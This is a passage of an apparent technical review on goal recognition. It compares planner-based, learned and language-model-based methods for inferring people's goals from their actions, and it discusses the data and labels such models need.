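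With at least three training recordings, the learned model was more accurate than goal mirroring for roughly the first 10% to 20% of the actions, and goal mirroring was more accurate after that. The weighted sum was about as accurate as the better of the two throughout, and substantially more accurate than both between about 3% and 30% of the way through, depending on the size of the training set. For an average sandwich, that range is roughly the second action to the seventeenth, early enough for a kitchen assistant to fetch something useful.

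More complex classifiers did no better than naive Bayes. An LSTM, the recurrent network that did well on Crystal Island, never exceeded 25% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among the five recipes. The other classifiers did much better when given the current state of the kitchen instead of the list of past actions, especially early on. The state includes what is already out on the counter, while a model given a list of actions has to learn their combined effect, which is hard with so few recordings.

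Early in a recording, tie-breaking did worse than the learned model once there were three or more recordings to train on. The kitchen model has 3,411 possible actions and 1,627 facts, and the planner often couldn't find the shortest plan within its limit of 340 seconds. Its plans were therefore too long by varying amounts. If the shortest plans for two recipes both take 60 actions but the planner finds plans of 60 and 63, one recipe clearly wins when the two should have tied, and it may be the wrong one. Tie-breaking then ignores the learned model when its evidence is most useful. In a simpler logistics domain, where the planner found better plans, tie-breaking did at least as well as either the planner or the learned model alone.

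The experiment used a staged setting, and Wilken and Cohausz acknowledge that the cooks may have behaved differently than they would at home. Annotators had also turned the recordings into clean sequences of actions, so the recognisers didn't have to handle camera errors, such as salt being identified as sugar. The researchers searched for the settings for w that performed best, and they don't mention keeping separate recordings for this search. If they used the test recordings, the weighted sum's lead is somewhat inflated.

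To test the method with more goals, the researchers added five recipes, such as spaghetti and a cheeseburger, and generated the behaviour with a program. At each step, the program either followed an optimal plan or chose a random action, with the probabilities of actions and objects depending on the recipe. The advantage of combining a planner with learned statistics grew, but the data were almost bound to favour the combination, because the program mixed efficient steps, which suit a planner, with unnecessary steps that depend on the goal, which suit a naive Bayes model. The real recordings are better evidence that people behave this way.

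Planning time is a practical obstacle. *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) replaced the full planner with landmark counting on the same 148 recordings. Finding the landmarks took about 170 seconds per recipe, but only once. Each update then took about 10 milliseconds, whereas the cost-difference method could take more than four minutes per recipe. Landmark counting also doesn't penalise wasted actions, so a cook who wanders around the kitchen still gets credit for completed steps. The learned model again did better early and the landmarks later, and combining them helped most between 5% and 35% of the way through.

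### Learned priors for a planner

The weighted sum combines two estimates of the same probability, one from the planner and one from the learned model. Bayes' rule combines the two sources more naturally, taking the prior from learned statistics and the likelihood from a planner.

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) test a recogniser of this kind on simulated pedestrians with 24 possible destinations. It takes its prior from where a pedestrian went on ten earlier trips and its likelihood from Boltzmann rationality. The prior alone identified the destination 12% of the time. Adding the likelihood raised accuracy to 35% halfway along the path and 93% at the end. A neural network trained on 2,040 simulated trips reached 36% at the halfway point and 56% at the end.

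The simulator made pedestrians follow nearly shortest paths, so the likelihood matched their behaviour by design. Doering and colleagues therefore treat this recogniser as a rough upper limit for the others. The comparison shows how much a planner adds when its assumption is correct, but not how much it would add for people who take detours. Ten earlier trips were still enough to improve on equal priors, and a phone or a car could easily collect that many from a real person.

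Learned statistics can also suggest which goals to consider when there are too many to list. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and observers guess what it is. Guesses can be any English word of three to eight letters, and the available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. The researchers' model completes partly built words using statistics about which letters follow which. A planner then checks how well each suggested word explains the moves so far.

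Suppose the player puts "i" on top of "nk", and the letter statistics suggest "pink". The player then puts "t" on top of "p". The letters "ink" are still there, so the statistics continue to suggest "pink", but a player who wanted to spell it would now have to take the "t" off. The planner therefore gives "pink" a low likelihood, and the model drops it. The model also divides each word's weight by the probability of suggesting it, so a word isn't rated as more likely just because the letter statistics suggest it often.

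In 16 scenarios shown to 100 people, the combined model matched human guesses slightly better than either the letter statistics alone or a planner that checked every possible word. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, it scored 0.33 to 0.36, compared with 0.30 to 0.32 for the statistics and 0.31 for the exhaustive planner. The planner helped most clearly in scenarios like the one with "pink", where both people and the combined model were considerably more accurate than the letter statistics. The researchers designed the moves themselves, so the experiment provides no evidence about how real players stack blocks.

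### Language models as the source of statistics

A language model has learned from text which goals are common and which objects people use for them, so it could replace statistics that researchers would otherwise have to collect. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that uses a language model only to translate a written description of an obstacle course into a form that a planner can use. The planner then calculates how likely a player's moves would be if the player were trying to reach each of three trophies. The system's answers correlated with people's judgements at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 alone.

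In one scenario, Alice walks four steps south, past a silver trophy three steps away and towards a bronze one five steps away. People and the combined system inferred that she wanted the bronze trophy, while GPT-4 chose the silver one. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models would probably avoid this mistake.

Language models can also help with evidence that a planner can't use, such as speech. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) describes a system called CLIPS, in which a language model estimates, for each possible plan, how likely a person following it would be to give a particular instruction. CLIPS combines these estimates with evidence from the person's actions, so an ambiguous request and an ambiguous movement can together identify the person's goal.

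Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use a language model to propose the goals themselves. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and the robot helps once it is confident about the goal. The robot isn't given a list of tasks, so it repeatedly prompts the language model for what someone in the kitchen might want to do next, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It stops once goals that have come up only once make up no more than 5% of the answers, and drops those goals. The prior for each remaining goal is its share of the retained answers. For example, if "open the oven" makes up 12 of 20 retained answers, its prior is 0.6.

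The joystick then provides the evidence. For each goal, the robot has a short program for carrying out the task, usually written by the language model, and it compares the direction in which the program would move the arm with the direction in which the person is pushing. The likelihood is

P(push | goal) ∝ exp(β × (similarity + 1))

where similarity is 1 if the directions match and −1 if they are opposite. This is a simpler substitute for a planner's costs, but it makes a similar assumption, that people push the way an efficient program would. The system can relax this assumption by rewriting a program after the person has demonstrated the task. It also caps every goal's probability at 0.95, and returns full control to the person if their movements fit none of the goals.

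Twelve people tested the system, and 11 preferred it to the three alternatives, which included steering the arm without help. With it, they completed tasks about as quickly and successfully as they did without help, but spent less time using the joystick. The system also identified their goals more accurately than a rival that relied on a language model. The study compared complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using joystick movements to update the language model's guesses.

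Other recent systems infer goals without a planner. *AutoToM* (2025) uses a language model to estimate every probability in the Bayesian calculation. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has a language model predict what a person would do under each goal and compare the predictions with what they did, which avoids computing an optimal policy for every goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose and score a person's possible goals in a shared cooking task, and uses planning only to choose the robot's next action.

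Whether a planner is still worth including depends partly on how well language models update their guesses as evidence accumulates. Gusmão and colleagues tested this on the same problems used to test the landmark-counting recogniser. GPT-4o included the true goal among its top answers in about 44% of problems when shown a tenth of the actions and about 45% when shown all of them, so it seems to have relied almost entirely on its prior. A model like this could suggest goals but would need a planner to weigh the evidence. GPT-OSS, a much smaller open model, improved from 67% to 97% over the same range.

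Some of GPT-OSS's early success came from returning several goals at once, almost five per problem when it had a tenth of the actions. On a measure that divides the credit among tied goals, it scored 28% at that stage, while the landmark recogniser scored 39%. With all the actions, GPT-OSS scored 94% and the landmark recogniser 89%. The landmark recogniser was better whenever some actions were missing, which is when an assistant would need an answer, but stronger language models may since have caught up.

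## Whether assuming optimal behaviour leads to the wrong goal

People often act inefficiently, so a model that assumes efficiency will often mispredict what they do next. It may still identify their goals correctly, because under Bayes' rule the odds between two goals depend only on their priors and the ratio of their likelihoods. If the model makes an action ten times too improbable under every goal, that ratio stays the same.

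### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose an office worker steps out of a lift on the way to either the canteen or a meeting room. Turning left is the shorter way to the canteen and turning right is the shorter way to the meeting room, but the corridor is a loop, so either turn leads to both. Straight ahead is a water fountain, which the worker visits first on one trip in five, whatever the destination. The table compares the worker's behaviour with two models. In the efficiency model, a visit to the fountain is a rare mistake. The habit model has the right frequency of fountain visits, but in it the direction the worker turns doesn't depend on the destination.

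| | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker going to the canteen | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Worker going to the meeting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Efficiency model, canteen | 0.735 | 0.02 | 0.245 |
| Efficiency model, meeting | 0.245 | 0.02 | 0.735 |
| Habit model, either goal | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With equal priors, the probability that the canteen is the worker's goal should still be 0.5 after a visit to the fountain. The efficiency model gives this result, because 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.02) equals 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2). After a left turn, the probability should be 0.75, and the efficiency model also gives this result, because it keeps the three-to-one ratio between the goals. The habit model gives 0.5 whatever the worker does.

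Yet the habit model predicts better by the measure researchers usually use to train such models, which is the probability a model gives to the recorded actions. The geometric mean of those probabilities is 0.35 for the habit model and 0.29 for the efficiency model. The efficiency model's top prediction is correct more often, 60% of the time compared with 40% for the habit model. Neither measure depends on the ratio between goals, so neither shows which model recognises goals better.

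The result changes if the detour is more common with one goal than the other. Suppose the worker fills a water bottle before 20% of meetings but only 2% of lunches. A visit to the fountain should raise the probability of the meeting from 0.5 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or 0.91. A model that gives the visit a probability of 0.02 under both goals leaves the meeting at 0.5, so it ignores strong evidence but doesn't favour the wrong goal.

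The detour misleads the observer only if it looks like progress towards the other goal. If the fountain were on the way to the canteen, an efficiency model might give the visit a probability of 0.1 if the goal is the canteen and 0.02 if it is the meeting. The observer would then give the canteen a probability of 0.83, when the correct figure is 0.09. The man who walks to the library along the canal causes the same kind of mistake.

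Errors in the ratio also compound. If a model overestimates the evidence for one goal by a factor of 1.5 at every step, the odds are wrong by a factor of about 58 after ten steps. An error of any size cancels out if it is the same under every goal.

Cancellation requires the model to give the action some probability, because Bayes' rule is undefined if the likelihood is zero under every goal. It also requires the recogniser to use Bayes' rule with real likelihoods, which several well-known recognisers don't do. Aimless wandering is no evidence for any goal, yet it makes the cost-difference method more confident and shifts goal mirroring towards the farther goal. GRAQL may have the same problem, as it did worse with six goals when Elhadad and colleagues added pointless turns to the actors' paths. Some of the failures that critics attribute to the optimal-agent assumption may therefore come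 from the scoring rule.

### A better predictor that infers worse

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that one model can predict people's behaviour better than another and still be worse at inferring their goals. Their proof uses nine observations, which we can treat as trips by the office worker. Of three trips to the canteen, two began with a left turn and one went straight on. Of six trips to the meeting room, two went straight on and four began with a right turn.

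The first model matches these frequencies exactly. The second gets the meeting trips wrong, with two-thirds going straight on and one-third turning right, so it makes the recorded actions only a quarter as probable. But both models are certain of the goal after a left or right turn, so only the three trips that went straight on separate them. With equal priors, the first model gives each goal 0.5 on those trips and the second gives the meeting 0.67. Two of the three did go to the meeting, so the second model does better. The product of the probabilities it gives to the true goals is 0.148, against 0.125 for the first. (The paper prints a smaller figure for the second model, with one factor of two-thirds too many, but the claim holds once this is corrected.)

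This example relies on equal priors, which are wrong because twice as many trips ended at the meeting room as at the canteen. The second model's error happens to make up for this. With the correct priors, the first model does better. The fountain example shows that the claim doesn't depend on wrong priors, because its equal priors are correct.

Milli and Dragan also used records of 60 people crossing a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or took points away from the player, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The players knew which set applied, and the observing program had to infer it. Some players only had to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and they tended to make extra loops over safe tiles to show that those tiles were safe.

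One version of the program assumed that people were noisily efficient, and the other that they were teaching. The teaching model predicted the second group's behaviour better, but the program that used it inferred the rules slightly less accurately, even for that group, though the difference could be due to chance. A mixture of the two models fitted the teachers' behaviour far better than either alone, but using it didn't improve the inferences. The experimenters set the rules, so they could check the inferences about real people against the right answer. However, these inferences were about what players were avoiding, not where they were going, which was the same for everyone.

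### Sokoban players as actors and observers

In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky compared likelihoods from planners with likelihoods from people's behaviour in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. They recruited 100 people online and excluded five who had taken an abnormal time or number of moves on more than three puzzles.

Participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of which were impossible, and could press a button to mark a puzzle as impossible. They then saw the same maps with two marked positions and judged which one another player was trying to push the box to. They made 20 of these judgements before seeing any moves and 40 after seeing three moves. The first two moves were forced, and the third was the player's first real choice. Participants answered on a six-point scale, from very confident in one goal to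 very confident in the other.

The researchers estimated the likelihood of that third move in three ways:

- The offline planner is the cost-difference method of Ramírez and Geffner, which compares complete plans.
- The online planner looks ahead for a while, makes a move and then plans again, so it can make mistakes. The researchers ran it 100 times and counted how often it chose the move.
- The likelihood from participants' own play is the share of them who chose the move when they had that goal themselves.

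The online planner and the play-based likelihood each had a second version that also used how long the player paused before the move. Zhang (2024), in *Planning and Goal Recognition in Humans and Machines*, reports how well every version fit participants' judgements, measured as the gain in log-likelihood over the offline planner with equal priors. A gain of 1 means that the model makes the full set of judgements about 2.7 times as probable as the offline planner does.

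| Likelihood | Equal priors | Prior favouring easy goals | Prior from participants' play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline planner | 0 | 52 | 54 |
| Online planner, moves only | 1,479 | 1,586 | 1,582 |
| Online planner, moves and pauses | 1,443 | 1,556 | 1,551 |
| Own play, moves only | 1,407 | 1,514 | 1,505 |
| Own play, moves and pauses | 1,516 | 1,501 | 1,504 |

The prior that favours easier goals adds five to the length of each goal's shortest solution, then makes each goal's probability proportional to the other goal's total. If the shortest solutions take 5 and 15 moves, the totals are 10 and 20, so the easier goal gets a prior of 0.67. These priors correlated at 0.91 with the average judgements participants made before seeing any moves.

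Records of the participants' own play fitted best with equal priors, and the online planner fitted best with the other two sets of priors. The records therefore gave no clear advantage over a planner that makes roughly human mistakes.

The offline planner probably did worse partly because some goals were impossible to reach, and it always ranks a possible goal above an impossible one. Observers instead judged by the player's move, and their confidence in the possible goal fell from 0.56 to 0.24 when the move pointed towards an impossible one. The offline planner also ranked the goals equally on two of the three types of map.

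Pausing is inefficient, but it can be evidence of a person's goal. A planner that only counts moves ignores this evidence. Participants paused for an average of 2.8 seconds before the key move when their goal was easy and 7.8 seconds when it was hard. Observers took this into account, and their confidence in the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after a quick move, but only to 0.75 after a long pause.

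These fits don't measure accuracy, because the researchers composed the moves and pauses themselves, so there was no real player with a goal to recognise. The puzzle-solving phase gives a rough idea of accuracy, because participants then had known goals. On maps where the direction of the key move was meant to reveal the goal, participants went the expected way 88% of the time and the online planner did so 82% of the time. If these rates are similar for both goals and the priors are equal, then after the expected move a recogniser would give the goal it suggests a probability of 0.88 using people's play and 0.82 using the planner. On average, learning from people would have slightly changed the recogniser's confidence but not which goal it chose.

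### Roundabout movements that people recognise quickly

Treger and Kaminka reanalysed an experiment in which people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects, along seven possible paths to each. People identified its goal quickly on the most roundabout path, but were slower, and sometimes wrong, on efficient movements. They hesitated longest when a path began like one that led to the other object.

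On every path, three rationality-based recognisers, including the cost-difference method and goal mirroring, settled on the correct object at the same point. Those points explained 39% of the variation in people's response times. For the first object alone, they explained only 9%, because the recognisers always settled on it early while people's response times varied.

The ratio of likelihoods helps to explain why people quickly recognised the goal on some inefficient paths. A wide curve away from one object is an inefficient way to reach the other, but it is strong evidence for that other object if the arm makes the curve only when reaching for it. If a path to each object begins with the same curve, no observer can tell the paths apart until they separate. A recogniser that immediately names the same object on both paths will be right on one and wrong on the other, so its early success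 on one path is not evidence of a better model.

Treger and Kaminka suggest that participants learned which paths to expect during the experiment. They wrote a recogniser that stores known paths and gives a goal the highest score if the observed movement matches one of its stored paths. Otherwise, it assumes that the arm will join the nearest stored path, and compares the cost of doing so with that of the most efficient route. The recogniser explained 69% of the variation in response times, and 80% when the researchers removed the path being observed from the store. In the second test, it also settled on the correct object sooner than the recognisers based purely on rationality. Knowing the arm's other paths therefore helped to identify its goal, although the movements were programmed and many resembled each other.

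Matching human judgements can also make a recogniser less accurate. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 people an agent collecting coloured parts and asked which of four items it was trying to build. They chose routes on which their two models disagreed. A model that included every possible plan correlated at 0.77 with people's answers, and one that gave more weight to plans that were easy to predict from the moves so far correlated at 0.92. They suggest that people consider only a few of the possible plans. If the agent did plan its whole route efficiently, the model that matched people's answers more closely would be worse at recognising its goal.

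A preference for efficient movement can itself come from learning. In *Learning the goal-structure of actions in a connectionist network without inverse planning*, Powers and Plaut (2018) built a neural network that predicts movements from regularities in those it has seen, without a list of possible goals. They compared its predictions with mouse movements that people made while predicting trajectories. Both sets of predictions initially favoured efficient motion, then quickly adjusted to the observed path. The model's adjustments also reflected intermediate targets that nobody had specified. But the model predicts where a movement will go and doesn't name a goal, so the results are evidence about prediction, and the fountain example shows that accurate prediction and correct goal recognition don't always go together.

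### Wrong models of the actor in reward inference

Researchers have studied the effects of a wrong model more systematically in reward inference, which uses people's behaviour to estimate how much they value different outcomes. The estimate is usually a point on a continuous scale rather than a choice from a list of possible goals.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured a model's error by its divergence from the person's real behaviour, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. They proved that if actions are continuous, even a tiny divergence can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof needs a contrived person, whose bias affects only the exact actions that the observer happened to record. Under an assumption that rules out such people, they proved that

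average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c is larger the more sharply each action favours one value of the reward over nearby values. The two averages are over possible records of behaviour and over the situations the person meets. This may seem to contradict Milli and Dragan, but the right-hand side is only a ceiling. A better predictor lowers the ceiling, and the actual error can still rise beneath it.

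Hong and colleagues also tested a case close to goal recognition. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used behavioural cloning to train a policy on these recordings, then had the observer infer the pad's horizontal position from the policy's behaviour. As they gradually changed the observer's model from a near-optimal pilot to the cloned one, the inferred position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the position. Because the cloned policy stood in for the players, the experiment doesn't show how closely a learned model can match real people.

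A small error in the inferred position is often harmless when an observer is choosing among fixed goals. If the possible pads are at the far left, centre and far right, the observer may still choose the correct one, but the same error could lead to the wrong choice if the pads were close together. More generally, if the evidence, correctly assessed, favours one goal over another by ten to one, the model's ratio must be wrong by more than a factor of ten to put the other goal first.

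The bound doesn't apply to most lists of goals, since goals like making breakfast and packing a lunch aren't points on a scale. The contrived example doesn't apply directly either, because it relies on continuous actions. With a short list of actions, a model that is close to the actor's behaviour must be roughly right about common actions but can be far wrong about rare ones. Giving a rare action a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 hardly changes the average divergence, but if the error affects only one goal, seeing that action changes the odds of that goal tenfold.

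The simulations in *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, are closer to goal recognition, because the observer chose from a fixed list of 64 possible reward settings in one set of environments and 25 in another. The actors had one of eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness or optimism. When the observer wrongly assumed they were noisily rational (Boltzmann-rational), the results could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted actor may head for a small reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find a larger one. The observer would then conclude that the actor values the small reward almost as much as the large one.

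The researchers scored each inference by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true setting, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. An observer could do worse than the prior on this score and still rank the true setting first more often than chance. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong amount still did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model.

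The Boltzmann assumption does little harm to accuracy when actors take nearly the shortest route. In the simulation by Doering and colleagues, a recogniser that used this assumption identified 68% of destinations after observing nine-tenths of the path, and 71% for pedestrians who were not in the training data.

If the observer has the right model of how someone behaves, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever its preferences. The typical probability the observer gave to the true set was 0.25, the same as guessing. A car that planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if it valued speed highly enough, and the typical probability rose to 0.50.

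The same can happen with destinations, but only until the efficient routes separate. Before then, an efficient actor's movements fit every destination, but a habit that differs between destinations can reveal the goal, as when the woman who likes the park takes her first step. Learning such habits is therefore most useful early in the journey. However, the simulated observers inferred goals better from irrational actors than from rational ones only when they had an accurate model of the irrationality, and an observer of real people would have to learn that model.

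## What data a learned model needs

To learn people's habits, a model needs records of what people did and what they were trying to do. Cameras and phones can record actions easily, but finding out each person's goal is harder, and how researchers do this affects what a model can learn.

### What a record has to contain

To train a behaviour model, researchers need the situation, the action and the goal at each step. For the woman who likes the park, one step might be "at the front door, went north, heading for the shop". A direct classifier needs only the sequence of actions and the goal.

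Researchers also need to know who performed each action. Otherwise they can't learn one person's habits, or hold back some people's records to test whether the model works on anyone new.

Many recordings of human behaviour don't include people's goals. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) describes 43 hours of video of 55 people in a shared office, filmed by 11 cameras over one working week. Annotators labelled six activities, such as using a computer, having a meal and being out of the room. Someone who is out of the room may be collecting a printout or going home, so these labels could train a model to recognise activities but not goals.

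Researchers often avoid the problem by choosing a goal and having a planner generate the behaviour. The goal is then certain, but the data contain no human behaviour. The choice of plan can also make a recogniser look better than it is. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* tested a landmark-based recogniser on several plans for each goal and found that its accuracy fell as it was given fewer actions, a decline that did not appear with the traditional data.

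### Where the goal label comes from

If researchers assign goals to participants, they know that the labels are correct and can collect as many records of each goal as they need. But the records don't show how often people choose each goal. If researchers send half the participants to the shop and half to work, the data can't show that most people go to work on a Monday. An observer that uses Bayes' rule can take the prior from a separate count of where people go, without records of their routes. Assigned goals can also change behaviour. Someone paid to reach a marked cell has little reason to change their mind or stop for coffee on the way.

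Some researchers prescribe more than the goal. In *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots* (2026), ten participants had to get information from a robot that was already talking to someone else. The researchers told them how much of a rush they were in, but let them decide whether and how to interrupt. In *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues also prescribed the actions, giving 348 people smart glasses and scripts to act out. In one script, participants put an object in a recycling bin while another kind of object lay in front of them. Their goal was to find out whether the second object was recyclable.

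Participants acted from scripts, so the scriptwriters decided which behaviour would signal each goal. Raters checked that participants had followed the script, and the researchers kept about 80% of the recordings. Other people picked the scripted goal from four options 93% of the time, but this test used only recordings on which annotators had largely agreed. The recordings are useful for testing whether a program can pick up intended clues, but a model trained on them would learn what the scriptwriters expected people to do.

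Researchers can let people choose their own goals and ask what they are. Yang and colleagues did this by having novices think aloud, which can also capture changes of mind. But talking takes attention and may slow people down or make them act more deliberately. Asking before they start misses later changes. People asked afterwards have to rely on memory and may describe a mistake as a deliberate detour.

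Researchers can also label a person's goal from where they ended up. Anschel and Keren grouped nearby endpoints of recorded pedestrian and vehicle paths, using a threshold of 3.5 metres and a minimum of five points, and treated each group as a candidate goal. This method works on natural behaviour and preserves how often people choose each destination, but it may miss an exit that very few people use. The label also shows only where someone left the recorded area, not where they went next.

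Outcome labels hide changes of mind too. In the earlier example, the woman set off east on one of ten walks to the shop and five of ten walks to work. Suppose that on another walk she sets off east for work, remembers that it is a holiday and goes to the shop instead. With equal priors, the probability that she is going to work when she later steps east is 0.73 if the observer labels this walk by its outcome, and 0.85 if the observer labels it by her original intention. Labelling by intention is better for working out where she currently means to go, but worse for predicting where she will end up.

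The remaining option is to have onlookers guess each person's goal. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), participants watched videos of interacting agents and picked each agent's most likely goal from a fixed list. This is a good way to study human judgement, but it can teach a recogniser the annotators' mistakes. Suppose annotators see only the first few steps of each walk by the man who likes the canal. If they expect him to take the shortest route, they will label most of his library walks "café", and a model trained on these labels will make the same mistake. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that researchers often use language models to add labels to existing video, which leaves no record of the true goals.

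Outcomes are usually the best labels for destinations, because most people get where they mean to go and the labels are easy to collect. Other goals, such as what someone wanted from the flight they booked, are harder to infer from the outcome, so researchers have to assign those goals or ask people what they were.

### Seven demonstrations or 70,000 decisions

Researchers have used very different amounts of data. The table includes recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019).

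| Study | Goals | Situations | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhadad and colleagues, grid | 2 to 6 | One fixed grid | 7 simulated paths per goal for training |
| Elhadad and colleagues, robot arm | 4 | One simulated arm | 150 simulated movements per goal for training |
| Wilken and Cohausz | 5 | One laboratory kitchen | 3 to 7 recordings in total where combining helped most |
| Carroll and colleagues | 1 | Five kitchens, each with its own model | 12 to 17 two-player games per kitchen |
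| Ha and colleagues | 7 | One game world | 893 sequences from 137 pupils |
| Min and colleagues, second game | 12 | One game world | 811,647 actions from 828 pupils |
| *Goal recognition via model-based and model-free techniques* | 2 to 10 | Four planning domains | 10,000 simulated plans for training in most settings |
| *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* | 2 per grid | Random six-by-six grids | About 70,000 decisions from 160 people for training |
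| Veerabadran and colleagues | 165 scripts | About ten types of location | 3,477 recordings from 348 people, for testing only |

These are the amounts researchers used, and fewer records might have been enough. The fixed grid explains the gap between seven paths and 70,000 decisions. In that grid, the actor always starts in the same cell and the obstacle never moves. A direct path to a goal crosses only about ten cells, so seven paths repeatedly show the same few choices. The model has to learn what the actor does in those cells, but it doesn't need a rule that works elsewhere.

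The start, the goals and the blocked cells varied across the random grids. If the experiment used up to 12 blocked cells, as the researchers' simulations did, there are about 30 trillion possible layouts, including some where a goal can't be reached. The 160 training participants played 2,400 games in total, so the network had to learn patterns that would hold in grids it had never seen.

The actors in the fixed grid were also programs that repeated their habits exactly. If a person takes the park route on nine trips out of ten, there is a 48% chance that seven recorded walks will all follow that route, which could leave the model far too confident.

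Researchers can reduce the data a model needs by giving similar situations similar descriptions. Carroll and colleagues designed their descriptions by hand because they had so few recordings. They described each situation with 64 numbers, including the positions of the nearest onion, dish and pot relative to the player. Two moments in different parts of the kitchen can then have nearly the same description, so the model can apply what it learned from one to the other.

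### Overcooked, one kitchen at a time

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone. This removed players who weren't trying, but it probably also removed some confused play, which a model of human behaviour should include.

The researchers then used behavioural cloning to train two models for each kitchen, each on half of the remaining games. One model served as a partner for training AI players, and the other stood in for a human in tests of those players. Each model learned from roughly 15,000 time steps of individual play. The cloned players sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three time steps in the same place.

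In three kitchens, most of the cloned players scored about as well as an average person. They did much worse in the other two, where the researchers had 12 and 15 games, compared with 16 or 17 elsewhere. The difference in the number of games is small, so the layouts were probably harder to learn. In one, neither player could make and deliver soup alone. In the other, the best strategy was to pass onions across a counter, which players had to discover.

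The models were still useful for training AI partners. In a study with 60 people, partners trained with the cloned players scored higher than those trained without human data in three of the five kitchens, and about the same as the best of those in the other two. But everyone in the recordings had the same goal, to deliver as much soup as possible, so the recordings can't show how behaviour differs between goals. To use the recordings for goal recognition, someone would first have to label smaller goals, such as fetching an onion or a plate.

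### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that recordings of behaviour, however many, cannot replace goal labels without further assumptions. The paper models a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a decision procedure, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some decision procedure connects the two. For example, one procedure ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

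Suppose an observer watches the man at the street corner but never sees where he ends up. He turns left on 60% of his walks. The observer knows that

share of left turns = P(café) × P(left | café) + P(library) × P(left | library)

The two priors sum to one, so this is one equation with three unknowns. All of these explanations fit it perfectly:

| Explanation | P(café) | P(left given café) | P(left given library) |
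|---|---|---|---|
| He always takes the short way | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| He always takes the long way | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| His goal doesn't affect his route | Any value | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If he turns left, the first explanation implies that he is certainly going to the café, the second implies that he is certainly going to the library, and the third leaves the prior unchanged. Watching him for another year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same left turns.

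Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Someone who is good at getting what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it. A description of the second person is hardly any longer, because it only has to reverse the first person's goal and the way they pursue it. Some of the shortest explanations are also the least informative, such as that the person wants nothing and simply acts this way.

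They also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is probably longer than these, because it would have to cover details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An observer therefore needs an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour, for example that people usually do things that help them get what they want. The optimal-agent assumption is an extreme version of this one.

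Goal labels remove much of the difficulty. Suppose the observer learns where the man was going on 100 walks, and finds that he turned left on 44 of 50 trips to the café and 40 of 50 trips to the library. The likelihood of a left turn is then about 0.88 for the café and 0.80 for the library, so all three explanations in the table are wrong. With equal priors, a left turn gives the café the correct probability of 0.52.

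Some ambiguity remains even with labelled walks. If he starts going to a museum, the observer has no labelled walks there and must assume that his habits carry over from other trips. The labels also don't show whether he likes the canal or wrongly believes it is the quickest way, though this doesn't affect the inference until something changes, such as the canal path closing. Outcome labels also assume that people end up where they wanted to go.

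### Learning biases instead of assuming them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn how an actor errs and then use this to infer its goals. The simulated actors moved around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven cells that carried a reward or a penalty. One actor was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where a move would take it, and one was underconfident. The other two were tempted by nearby rewards, and only one of them planned around the temptation. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its actions partly at random.

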